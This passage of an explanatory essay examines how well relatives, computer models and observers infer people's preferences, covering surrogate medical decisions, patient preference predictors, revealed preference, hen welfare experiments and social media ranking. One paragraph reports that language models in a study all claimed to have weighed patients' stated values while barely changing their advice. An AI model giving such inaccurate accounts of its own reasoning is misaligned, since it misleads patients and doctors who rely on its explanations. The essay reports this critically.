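The predictions were closer to the predictor's own answers than to the relative's. The last row best measures what the predictor knew about the relative specifically, because it excludes anything the predictor could have got right by giving their own answers.

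The three figures also allow a rough estimate of how similar the relatives really were. Call the correlation between their two actual rankings *s*. The standard formula for removing the influence of a third variable gives:

(0.42 − 0.68*s*) / √[(1 − 0.68²)(1 − *s*²)] = 0.26

This makes *s* about 0.35. The calculation is only approximate because it treats averages as if they described a single pair, but it suggests that people assumed their relatives were about twice as similar to them as they actually were. It also suggests that people would have scored about 0.35 by submitting their own ranking as the prediction, and that everything else they knew about the relative raised the score only to 0.42.

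Projecting, then, isn't a foolish strategy for someone with little else to go on, but the danger is overconfidence. On average, participants rated their confidence in deciding for their relative at 3.35 on a scale from 0 to 4. Married couples were the most confident, but Hammami and colleagues found no sign that they predicted better than siblings. The participants were fairly young, with an average age of 35, and mostly healthy, so many may never have had a reason to discuss these things.

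Other errors go in a consistent direction. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, Hara, Ajitomi and colleagues (2026) asked 218 patients what was important to them and asked 324 people the patients trusted to predict their answers. Among the patients, 88% valued independence in daily life and 74% valued not being a burden to family, but only 65% and 52% of the predictions included these. Only 37% of patients chose long life, but 52% of predictions included it. The people predicting may have been projecting their own values, but the researchers didn't ask about those, so the data can't show whether they were.

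For treatment, Hara and colleagues instead asked the relatives what they themselves would want the patient to receive. Of the relatives, 55% wanted treatment to continue until the person was satisfied with it, compared with 30% of the patients. A doctor who asks a family "What would you like us to do?" may therefore get quite a different answer from one who asks "What would she want?" But asking the second question may not entirely solve the problem. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't completely put their own aside.

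### Deciding together

If one relative is wrong a third of the time, asking several can cancel out some of the errors, but only if the relatives make different ones. If a whole family shares a mistaken belief about what a grandfather wants, a vote will produce the same mistake. A vote can even be less accurate than asking one person, as when his wife knows what he wants but his children, who don't, outvote her.

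Frey and colleagues studied 64 families. One randomly chosen member of each family played the patient and answered questions about 24 medical situations. The others predicted those answers, first alone and then together, discussing them until they agreed. The researchers also calculated what a majority vote would have decided.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A family member picked at random | 67% |
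| The surrogate the patient chose | 68% |
| The relative the law would appoint | 70% |
| The family, after discussion | 71% |
| The family, by majority vote | 72% |

The differences are too small to show that any method is better than the others. The score for voting also depended on how the researchers counted ties, which occurred 17% of the time. They counted a tie as "no treatment" because they expected relatives to overestimate how often patients want treatment. Counting ties as "treat" would have lowered the accuracy to 64%. However, in the scenarios where patients' opinions were split, only the group methods did clearly better than chance.

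Since the methods were about equally accurate, Frey and colleagues argue that people's preferences about the procedure should count for more. They had asked another 618 people online, and 50 older people, to rank ways of making the decision. The rankings were largely the same whether people imagined being the patient or the surrogate. People most wanted a surrogate chosen by the patient, then a family discussion, then a family vote. A doctor and a legally appointed relative ranked lower, and a statistical prediction rule, the forerunner of today's computer predictors, ranked last.

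Many patients don't want their surrogate to follow their predicted wishes strictly. Hammami and colleagues asked participants how relatives should decide for them if they were unconscious. Forty-three percent wanted equal weight given to their own wishes and to what their loved ones thought best, 38% put their own wishes first, and 19% put their loved ones' opinion first. A son who departs from his best guess about his mother's wishes may therefore be doing what she wanted. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* found that over half of patients favoured leaving decisions to a surrogate, and that this preference was especially strong in Asian populations.

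But surrogates may also depart from a patient's wishes without such permission. Five of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* said they decided by the patient's best interests, not by substituted judgment. In a survey experiment summarised in NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients*, people were more willing to override a wish for life-extending treatment when the patient had dementia, and more willing to override a wish for comfort care when the patient didn't. Better predictions wouldn't prevent these overrides, because the surrogate already knows what the patient wants.

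### The value of presents

Gift givers also have to guess what someone else wants, and economists have measured their errors in money. Joel Waldfogel (1993), in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, asked economics students at Yale to estimate what givers had paid for their holiday presents. He then asked what the students would have been willing to pay for the same things, leaving aside any sentimental value. On average, the students estimated that the givers had spent $438 and said they would have paid $313 themselves.

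In a second survey, Waldfogel asked how much cash would be just as good as each present, again ignoring sentimental value. That question is closer to willingness to accept, and the loss was smaller, much as Ana's concert ticket looked less wasteful at her selling price than at her buying price. Across the two surveys, he estimated the loss at between a tenth and a third of the presents' price. Friends chose best, and their presents kept nearly all of their value, while presents from grandparents, aunts and uncles kept less than two thirds.

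Two published comments on Waldfogel's paper reported the opposite result. Solnick and Hemenway (1996) asked people for the smallest sum of money that would make them as happy as each present, again leaving aside sentimental value. Waldfogel used almost the same question in his second survey, but Solnick and Hemenway's respondents valued their presents, on average, at more than twice the estimated cost. A few very high answers can produce such an average. If ten presents cost £20 each, and nine are worth £16 to their owners while one is worth £280, the average value is more than double the price, even though nine of the presents are worth less than they cost.

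List and Shogren (1998) asked students to name the least they would accept for each present they had received, then bought some of the presents with real money in an auction. A random draw helped determine the price, and a seller's own offer never set the amount she received, so she had no reason to exaggerate. The students valued their presents at 21% to 35% more than the estimated cost.

| Experiment | Sentimental value | Real sales? | Value compared with cost |
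|---|---|---|---|
| Waldfogel | Excluded | No | 10% to 33% lower |
| Solnick and Hemenway | Excluded | No | More than twice as high |
| List and Shogren | Included | Yes | 21% to 35% higher |

No single change in wording or incentive explains the change from a loss to a gain. Switching from a buying price to something like a selling price reduced the loss Waldfogel found but didn't remove it. Solnick and Hemenway found a gain without using real money or counting sentimental value. However, they questioned different people than Waldfogel did, a few very high answers may have raised their average, and some people may have been unable to leave out sentimental value when told to. List and Shogren used real money and also counted sentimental value, so their result can't show which of the two mattered.

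When sentimental value is counted, a gain doesn't show that givers predict tastes well. Suppose a grandmother spends £40 on a jumper for which her grandson would have paid £25 in a shop. Because it came from her, he wouldn't part with it for less than £55. The present lost £15 in value by Waldfogel's method and gained £15 by List and Shogren's, although she misjudged his taste in jumpers by the same amount in both cases.

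## Can a computer model predict a patient's wishes better than the family?

In several studies, a stranger could have matched the relatives' accuracy by giving the most common answer for every patient. A computer model could do better than the stranger with data on which answer is most common among people like the patient. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a tool, the *patient preference predictor*, in 2014.

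Building the model would start with a large survey asking people about their age, education, religion, health, general attitudes and relevant experiences, and which treatment they would want in various imaginary situations, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains. A statistical model would link people's characteristics to their choices. When a patient could no longer decide for herself, doctors would enter her characteristics and get an estimate of how likely she was to want a given treatment.

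*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, who is in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The predictor might predict that most young women of her background would refuse it.

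But S may not be like most young women of her background. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised version, the P4, which would *fine-tune* a language model on S's writing and past decisions. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of text, which changes how likely it is to produce particular words. The text could include her emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to health questionnaires, and developers could train the model for longer on medical material than on her shopping history. If she had filled in no questionnaires, her relatives could answer questions about her. The model would predict which treatments S would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want the decision made, including how much say her family should have.

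The tool's developers don't want it to predict every choice a patient would make. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* gives the example of a patient who would refuse a drip only because of a morbid fear of needles. The developers think the tool should recommend the drip because it fits the patient's deeper values. Its output would then be an interpretation of those values, which is harder to test than a prediction of the patient's choice. A study that compared the output with the patient's own answer would count that recommendation as a mistake.

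### Tests of language models

In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues reported that a prototype trained on dilemmas was 81.7% accurate in a test with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. With so few patients, chance could have changed this figure considerably. If accuracy varied between patients with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 72% to 91%. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how well a stranger would have done on the same questions.

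Two larger studies used GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced several times. Both used synthetic patients, which researchers generate by computer from real patients' answers. The first, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, had 50 synthetic cancer patients each make 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. When the researchers varied the number of examples, accuracy was 53% with five, which is barely better than guessing. It rose to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

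The same group got more accurate predictions for 605 synthetic kidney patients in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026). GPT-4 correctly predicted 75.5% of choices between two donor kidneys after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient, and 80% after five. Much of the 75.5% accuracy probably came from preferences nearly everyone shares, such as wanting a kidney that works for longer, because one choice reveals little about a person's priorities.

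Synthetic patients are easier to predict than real ones in some ways, because they don't misread questions or worry about their children. But the statistical model behind the kidney patients includes some randomness, which limits how accurate any predictor can be, including newer language models that might do better than GPT-4. If a synthetic patient would pick the first kidney 80% of the time, even someone who knew her priorities exactly would be wrong about that choice one time in five.

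Learning from a person's examples may also be harder than these results suggest. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested how well models could predict individuals' views about which patient should receive a kidney. Showing language models 20 of a person's decisions hardly improved their predictions. A simple neural network fitted to the same decisions reached 82% accuracy in one version of the task and 76% in another, so the decisions contained enough information about the person, but the language models didn't use it well. Fine-tuning might work better than showing a model examples, but that would need to be tested separately.

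The P4's developers are encouraged by an experiment in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and built a simulation of each person from the transcript. The simulations' reported accuracy of about 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would have matched 0.85 × 80% = 68% of people's answers, the same as the average for human surrogates. The surrogates answered different questions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the 85% doesn't show that the simulations are more accurate than surrogates.

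A model also has to use what it knows about a patient's values. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four language models on two medical cases, adding patient statements such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". Every response included a claim that the model had taken the patient's values into account, but on average the statements moved recommendations by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale from conservative to aggressive treatment. Without any stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2, so the choice of model could matter more than what the patient said.

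This is weak evidence about medical practice, because there were only two cases and the models rated the aggressiveness of their own advice. A small shift may also be correct when one treatment is clearly best. But the result shows that a model's statement that it considered a patient's values is poor evidence that those values made much difference to its advice.

### Did the model beat the family?

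The best evidence from real people comes from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025), which used survey answers from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third also included personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's partners, who were right around 58% of the time according to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure.

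*Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,469 people from the same Swiss survey and found that 65.2% wanted resuscitation, so a stranger who guessed that each of them did would again have been right most of the time.

| Who predicts | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| Partners | 58% |
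| A stranger who always says "resuscitate" | 65% |
| The best model | 71% |

The samples differ somewhat, so the stranger's score is only an estimate. Still, the score suggests that most of the model's lead over the partners came from information about what people generally want, and that all the information about the individual added perhaps five or six points.

The partners' score may also be misleadingly low, because many of them answered "don't know". Suppose that out of 100 partners, 58 are right, 22 are wrong and 20 don't know. If "don't know" counts as an error, their accuracy is 58%, but among those who gave an answer it is 72.5%. A hospital could then do better by asking the partner first and using the model only when the partner doesn't know.

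Code & Cure's hosts also report that basic facts such as age and sex predicted people's answers better than their values or medical history did. If other studies find the same, there is less reason to collect years of someone's emails to predict their wishes.

### Statistics about other people

Suppose doctors stop S's tube feeding because 80% of women like her would refuse it. Some philosophers object that this fails to respect S, even if she would refuse it too, because the decision is based on evidence about other women rather than on her own reasons.

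Earp and colleagues reply that we don't hold relatives to this standard. If S had told her sister last week that she would refuse a feeding tube, most people would accept the sister's report even if she had no idea why S felt that way. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a surrogate must understand the patient's reasons. But if S had wanted the tube, her sister would probably have heard something different, while the survey result would have been the same. A predictor that relies on group statistics will be wrong every time about people who disagree with others like them.

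But ignoring the statistics doesn't necessarily help those people. If relatives make more mistakes than the predictor, relying on them means more patients get treatment they would have refused or miss treatment they would have wanted. Some patients have no relative to ask, and for them the statistics may be the only evidence available.

Patients may also care how other people work out their wishes. In the surveys by Frey and colleagues, people ranked a statistical rule last among ways of deciding. But Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. These results are compatible, since people who lose confidence in their family may still not trust a computer.

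The developers would let people refuse the tool or choose which of their data it uses. This helps only people who choose while they still can, and many of them could write down their treatment wishes at the same time. The developers answer that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write down their wishes, and that what people write often doesn't cover the situation that arises.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

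The personalised version is supposed to avoid the problem with group statistics by using the patient's own words. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it can't do this usefully. She imagines Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived.

If Alice recently messaged a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and dependent on a machine, her family can read the message themselves. They can also see when she sent it and whether she was joking, which the model's answer would leave out. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer, but it will be based on patterns in other people's writing. The answer might sound like Alice, and her family wouldn't know they were getting group statistics.

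Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Alice might have spent years defending her church's view that withdrawing life support is a sin, then privately told a friend that she had begun to doubt it. A fine-tuned model would tend to repeat the view that appears most often in her writing. Giving extra weight to private messages wouldn't solve this, because she also defended the church's view in private messages to her family.

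Marchegiani would instead use AI to search for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources. The family and doctors would then decide what the statements mean. This is more transparent, but it exposes more of the patient's private life, and the software's output still includes some interpretation. In Marchegiani's example, the system lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment. But plenty of people want every possible treatment and are also happy to donate their organs after they die.

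Her dilemma also leaves out the possibility that many weak clues could add up to a good prediction, even if none of them would persuade anyone alone. Suppose Alice's records contain three independent clues, each of which is right 65% of the time, and that without them she would seem equally likely to accept or refuse life support. If all three suggest that she would refuse, the probability that she would is 0.65³ / (0.65³ + 0.35³), or about 86%, though a family reading the same records might dismiss each clue.

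Real clues are rarely independent, and a model might combine them badly, so this only shows that a personalised predictor could be useful. Researchers would still have to compare its predictions with those of relatives who had seen the best search results from the same records.

### What counts as a correct prediction?

All the accuracy figures for real patients depend on treating people's answers to hypothetical questions as the truth. The Swiss resuscitation survey gives a good reason to doubt those answers. Only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old has less than a one-in-four chance of leaving hospital alive after resuscitation outside a hospital. The true figure in Switzerland is below 8%. Meier and colleagues found that refusal was 18 percentage points more likely among people who knew the odds, after adjusting for differences such as age and health. In earlier studies, most patients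 declined resuscitation when told the odds before being asked.

A model trained on the survey would therefore learn to reproduce choices that partly rest on a mistake. A wife who knows the odds of success and how her husband feels about pointless treatment might say that he would refuse resuscitation. If he ticked "resuscitate" because he believed it usually works, her answer would be scored as wrong and the model's as right. Anyone who thinks that only informed preferences count should instead judge the wife right and the model wrong.

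About 30% of patients also change their end-of-life preferences in ways that are hard to predict, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. If each change reversed a yes-or-no answer, relatives or a computer model that predicted every patient's current wishes correctly would be right for only about 70% of patients when the predictions were needed.

Predictions are difficult to check against real emergencies. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a project using patient data from Harborview, a Seattle hospital. The project's developer can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and confirms it. Patients who died after treatment stopped can't report that they wanted it to continue. Survivors may also judge the decision by how things turned out, and *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* found no study that had corrected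 for this bias.

The P4's developers accept that nobody can know for certain what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. They suggest asking people who are about to lose capacity which treatment they would want, then comparing their answers with predictions based on older data and, where possible, with what they say after recovering. This would be a much better test than asking healthy people to imagine being in a coma. It would be better still if the researchers first explained the likely results of each treatment.

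### When a prediction changes the answer

A computer model could also influence the wishes it is meant to predict. The developers mention a proposal to have the P4 draft a patient's written instructions, which the patient would then approve or edit. People often accept default options, so a patient might sign a form that she would never have written. If the choice-blindness findings apply here, a patient who reads that she values independence over long life may come to agree.

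The risk that a prediction will influence what patients want is more immediate now that developers are designing these tools for patients who can still speak for themselves. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that takes people through scenarios to learn how their priorities change with the circumstances. Doctors and relatives influence patients too, and some of that influence is welcome, because people often form their views by talking them over. But one widely used model could push thousands of patients in the same direction. Researchers could measure the effect by asking patients what they want before and after they see the prediction, and showing some of them a deliberately wrong prediction.

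Families may also find a prediction hard to reject. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if the P4 works as well as its supporters hope, surrogates and doctors might be morally or even legally obliged to follow it, whatever they think is best for the patient. The developers want families to be free to ignore it. That may be hard in practice, since a son who rejects the prediction will have to explain to his sisters why he thinks it is wrong about their mother.

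## Can a person's values be read from their choices?

Relatives and computer models have to predict what an unconscious patient would choose. Most people can choose for themselves, so others can learn about their preferences by watching what they choose. If Ana buys tea every time a café offers her tea or coffee at the same price, they can presume she prefers tea without asking her. Economists call a preference inferred from a person's choices a *revealed preference*.

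Samuelson, whose 1938 proposal began this approach, required only that choices be consistent. If a person picks x when she could have had y, she must never pick y when she could have had x. In symbols, with C(S) for the option she picks from a set of options S:

If C(S) = x and S contains y, then C(T) ≠ y for every set T that contains x.

A basket of goods counts as available to a shopper who can afford it. Suppose concerts and films swap prices between March and April.

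| Month | Concert | Film | Ana buys | She spends | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | £20 | £10 | 6 concerts, 2 films | £140 | £100 |
| April | £10 | £20 | 2 concerts, 6 films | £140 | £100 |

In March, Ana could have bought the April basket for £40 less than she spent, but she turned it down. In April, she turned down the March basket, which would also have cost less than the one she bought. No fixed ranking of the two baskets explains both choices, so either her tastes changed or something else differed between the two months.

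If Ana's choices had been consistent, an economist could have inferred a lot from them. For example, if prices changed and she could still afford the basket of goods she used to buy, the economist could conclude that she was no worse off by her own ranking, without measuring how much she enjoyed anything.

### The hens and the committee

Choices are especially useful when the chooser can't speak and the experts have little to go on except their own reactions. In 1965 a British government committee on intensive farming, led by the zoologist Rogers Brambell, recommended against fine hexagonal wire for the floors of hens' cages, perhaps because thin wire looks painful to stand on. When Hughes and Black let hens choose between floors in 1973, the hens chose the fine hexagonal wire over a heavier mesh, possibly because the finer mesh supports the foot at more points.

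This is good evidence on a narrow question. The hens could feel the floors under their feet and had no reason to mislead anyone, but they could choose only among the floors that Hughes and Black gave them. When Dawkins (1978), in *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, offered hens grass as well as wire, they preferred grass, and they entered a small cage with a grass floor rather than a larger one with wire. The earlier hens' choices showed that the committee was wrong about which wire was better, but not that the hens liked standing on wire.

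Choices also depend on what the animal is used to. Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, found that hens from battery cages preferred an outdoor run, but only once the run had become familiar. A researcher who stopped after the first few trials might have concluded that caged hens don't mind cages. The hens showed no preference between a battery cage and a large indoor pen. Dawkins suggested that the two may not have seemed different enough to them.

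Later experimenters disagreed about how hens trade litter against space. *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (Dawkins, 1981) reported that hens would enter cages so small that they could hardly turn around in order to reach a floor covered with litter. But *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types* (Lagadic and Faure, 1987), in which hens performed a trained action to get a reward, found that they gave litter a low priority compared with extra space. Both methods showed that hens prefer litter to wire and large cages to small ones, but they gave different results for the relative importance of floor and space, which a farmer who can afford only one improvement needs to know.

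Even when a hen chooses consistently, her choices may not reflect everything that affects her. In an experiment described by Poultry Hub (2012), hens in a Y-shaped maze chose between a tray of peat moss to bathe in and the company of a familiar hen. Some got two minutes with the peat when they chose it, and others got 20 or 45. All three groups chose peat more often than chance, and the two-minute group showed no sign of losing interest. Their choices therefore revealed little about how much a longer bath was worth to them. And if a floor feels comfortable today but injures feet over six months, a hen's choice today can't reveal the injury, which a vet would have to find by examining her feet.

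### The polite guest

People can break Samuelson's condition for good reasons. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest who wants as much cake as he can get without being greedy, so he never takes the biggest slice. If his host offers a small slice and a medium one, he takes the small one. If the host also offers a large slice, he takes the medium one. These choices violate the condition, because he picks the small slice over the medium one and then the medium over the small, but he follows the same rule both times.

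A host who saw only the first choice would conclude that the guest likes small slices, and might cut him a thin one next time. She would be wrong to assume that the choice reflected only his taste in cake, because manners also influenced it.

A defender of revealed preference can reply by describing the options more fully. "A medium slice when it is the biggest" and "a medium slice when a bigger one is left" are different options, so the guest has never reversed himself. This reply works, but it can make anyone's choices consistent. Ana's March and April baskets also become different options if the description includes the month. If every difference between two situations may count, no choices can ever conflict, and the consistency condition rules out nothing. Someone has to decide which differences matter to the chooser, and that requires knowing something about his reasons.

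### Choices depend on beliefs

Hausman objects that a choice shows a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. His example is Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. Romeo could have lived with Juliet and chose to die, but he didn't prefer death to a life with her. He preferred death to life without her, and mistakenly thought those were his only options.

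The same difficulty arises with small choices. Suppose Ana refuses a £20 concert ticket. She may think the concert is worth £18 and be sure the singer will turn up. Or she may think it is worth £50 but believe there is only a 30% chance the singer will turn up, which makes the ticket worth £15 to her. Her refusal fits both explanations. A friend who accepts the first will stop inviting her to concerts, but if the second is true, she would love to go if someone could reassure her about the singer.

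Seeing more of Ana's choices can help the friend. If Ana would pay at most £3 for a betting slip that pays £10 if the singer appears, she seems to think the chance is about 30%, and the friend can work back to the £50. Decision theorists have shown that, with enough choices of this kind, one can infer both a person's beliefs and their preferences. But they assume that the person bets sensibly given what they believe and want. If Ana might not, the friend also has to estimate how well she bets.

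### Three agents who act alike

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can learn very little about a person's values from their choices without assuming that the person is rational. They divide a person into two parts, a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants to take it. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes, and turns the reward function into behaviour, which is all the observer sees.

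Take someone who drinks coffee every morning and tea every evening. At least three agents would do exactly that.

| Agent | Morning: coffee, tea | Evening: coffee, tea | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the drink with the higher number |
| Perfectly mistaken | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the drink with the lower number |
| Without a goal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, whatever the numbers |

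The first agent gets the drink she wants twice a day. The second wants the opposite drink each time and always chooses the wrong one. The third wants nothing and follows a routine. Someone who wanted to help would leave the first alone, swap the second's drinks, and could do nothing for the third.

Watching for longer doesn't help, because the same three agents can be constructed for any pattern of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, for any reward function, some planner would turn it into that behaviour, because a planner can be defined to produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

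Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second and third agents, even though they may seem silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A complete explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. All three agents in the table can be built by adding a few short instructions to that description, so they are among the simplest explanations available.

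A sensible account of someone's goals is also about as simple as its opposite, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them. A programmer can turn one into the other by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse them back, which takes hardly any extra code. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe. Each agent in the table might then take 1,020 bits. An account that most people would find reasonable, with sensible goals and ordinary human biases, might take 1,500, and its reverse 1,510.

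Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable account is longer than the silly ones, but the proof doesn't establish this. They argue that a reasonable account has to specify many biases, such as how far an irrelevant number will sway a person's offer for chocolate and how far for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. In everyday life, relatives who have watched the same man for 40 years may still argue about whether he works late because he loves his job or because he can't stop.

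People nevertheless read each other's goals fairly well and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from watching behaviour. The modest assumption that people have goals and usually move towards them rules out the second and third agents, but not the first, who never makes a mistake and wants to do exactly what she does. To rule her out, an observer needs a view about which actions are mistakes. Asking her what she wants doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because her answer is behaviour too, and the observer has to assume that people mostly say what they mean.

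### The gun to the head

Some economists come close to treating real people as the first agent, even when those people seek treatment for their behaviour. Bryan Caplan argues for this in *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), which builds on the work of Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth. Economists explain behaviour by constraints, which limit what a person can do, and by preferences among the options that remain. Caplan thinks that physical diseases mostly tighten constraints, as when a paralysed man can't walk, but that most mental illnesses are unusual preferences. In his view, an alcoholic has a very strong taste for alcohol compared with work and family, and someone with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) dislikes work and loves variety.

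Caplan proposes a "Gun-to-the-Head Test" for doubtful cases. He reasons that if a threat would make an alcoholic stop drinking, the alcoholic could have stopped all along and preferred not to, whereas no threat will make a paralysed man walk. He adds that much milder incentives often work, since drug users buy less when prices rise and many heavy users will abstain for a moderate payment. He suspects that many alcoholics who say they want to stop are avoiding blame.

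In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied that this misdescribes what patients want. He estimates that about 95% of people who see a psychiatrist outside hospital go voluntarily. He describes a man who stays sober for three years, attending Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week, then gets drunk after one terrible day and is so ashamed that he attempts suicide. It would be strange to explain the three years of meetings as a cover for his love of drink.

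Caplan answers in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* that people can regret their preferences without being ill. He compares the alcoholic with Judas, who betrayed Jesus and hanged himself out of remorse. He also points out that people say "I can't come to your party" when they mean they don't want to, and hardly notice that it is untrue.

In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), Alexander turned the test on physical illness. A mother has looked forward to her child's wedding for years, but a migraine keeps her in a dark room. She would go if someone threatened to shoot her, so by Caplan's test she preferred the dark room. Alexander gives the motives invented strengths:

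| Situation | For going | For staying in | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No migraine | 100 | 20 | Goes |
| Migraine | 100 | 200 | Stays in |
| Migraine and a gun | 9,999 | 200 | Goes |

The gun changes what she does by giving her a new reason to go. Her response shows that she could have gone, but not how much she cares about the wedding, which is the same in every row. An observer who knew only that she was absent would badly underestimate how much she cares.

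Caplan could reply that a migraine removes the option of attending the wedding without pain, just as he says in his original article that a cold puts "not sneezing" outside a person's reach. The mother would then face a constraint. But a depressed man could likewise say that his illness removes the option of a day's work without misery, and no threat would bring that option back. As with the slices of cake, whether someone faces a constraint depends on how the observer describes the options, and the test can't show which description is right.

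Alexander proposes separating *goals*, which people want to have, from *urges*, which they would rather be without. He admits this has awkward results. A gay man in a strict religious community may wish he were straight, and someone of normal weight may resent an ordinary appetite because she wants to look like a model. Caplan had raised a similar point about gay teenagers who would take a pill to change their attractions. People can want to be rid of a desire because others disapprove of it, so that wish is imperfect evidence of what they value.

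Both writers' models imply that people always act on their strongest desire. The philosopher Chandra Sripada questions this in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences* (2022), arguing that thoughts and urges arise by themselves and that people have a limited ability to suppress them. A woman with ADHD might ignore 99% of distractions. If she faces 200 in a working day, the chance that she ignores them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Threatening her with a gun would show that she can ignore the next distraction, which she nearly always does anyway.

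This explains well why a single threat is a poor test of a long-lasting problem. It is less convincing against Caplan's evidence about payments, since users who abstain for weeks to earn money control themselves for more than a moment. Still, if a payment helps someone abstain, that doesn't show he preferred the drug before. The payment may have given him the extra reason he needed to do what he already wanted.

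Sripada also asks why a depressed patient who most wants to stay in bed goes to the clinic every week to get rid of that desire. One answer is that her strongest desire changes, from treatment on Tuesday afternoon to staying in bed on Wednesday morning. That keeps the link between choice and desire, but it leaves an observer with two conflicting choices, as with the investor who plans to invest and then backs out.

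Caplan doubts that such conflicts are common. If they were, he says, stickK.com, a website where people stake money on keeping their resolutions, would be a technology giant. But the people with the worst conflicts may have good reason not to use it. Alexander imagines a drinker whose motives for sobriety add up to 150 and whose urge to drink is 180. If staking a large sum raises the first total to 170, he still drinks and loses the money.

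Alexander has the better argument about what patients value, because a person who could have acted differently may still have acted against most of what she cares about. Caplan's test measures whether a big enough incentive would change what someone does, which is useful for designing a treatment or a tax. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander adds that difficulty comes in degrees. He imagines a demon that controls his leg nerves with a dimmer switch. At 25% he can shuffle along in great pain if his life depends on it, and at 24% he can't. On Caplan's test, his trouble walking is a preference at 25% and a constraint at 24%, though the two settings barely differ.

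### What Twitter users clicked on and what they wanted

Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on a huge scale. In 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes. The company's own experiments showed that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with posts in chronological order, so judged by their behaviour, users preferred the ranking.

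In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users directly about their preferences. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown each of 806 people and the ten latest posts from accounts each person followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. Their answers are *stated preferences*, meaning preferences inferred from what people say when asked.

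Overall, users rated the posts chosen by the ranking 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the other set, but they rated its political posts 0.18 lower. Both differences are small, so although the ranking succeeded in holding people's attention, it did little to show them more of the posts they said they wanted. The ranking also selected angrier posts (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more posts hostile to the user's political opponents (by 0.24).

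If a woman writes a furious reply to a political post, the software will predict that she'll engage with similar ones. She may have enjoyed the argument, or she may have felt unable to let an insult pass and wished she had never seen the post. Twitter's records would look the same in both cases, much as records of the first two agents' choices in the table of drinks would.

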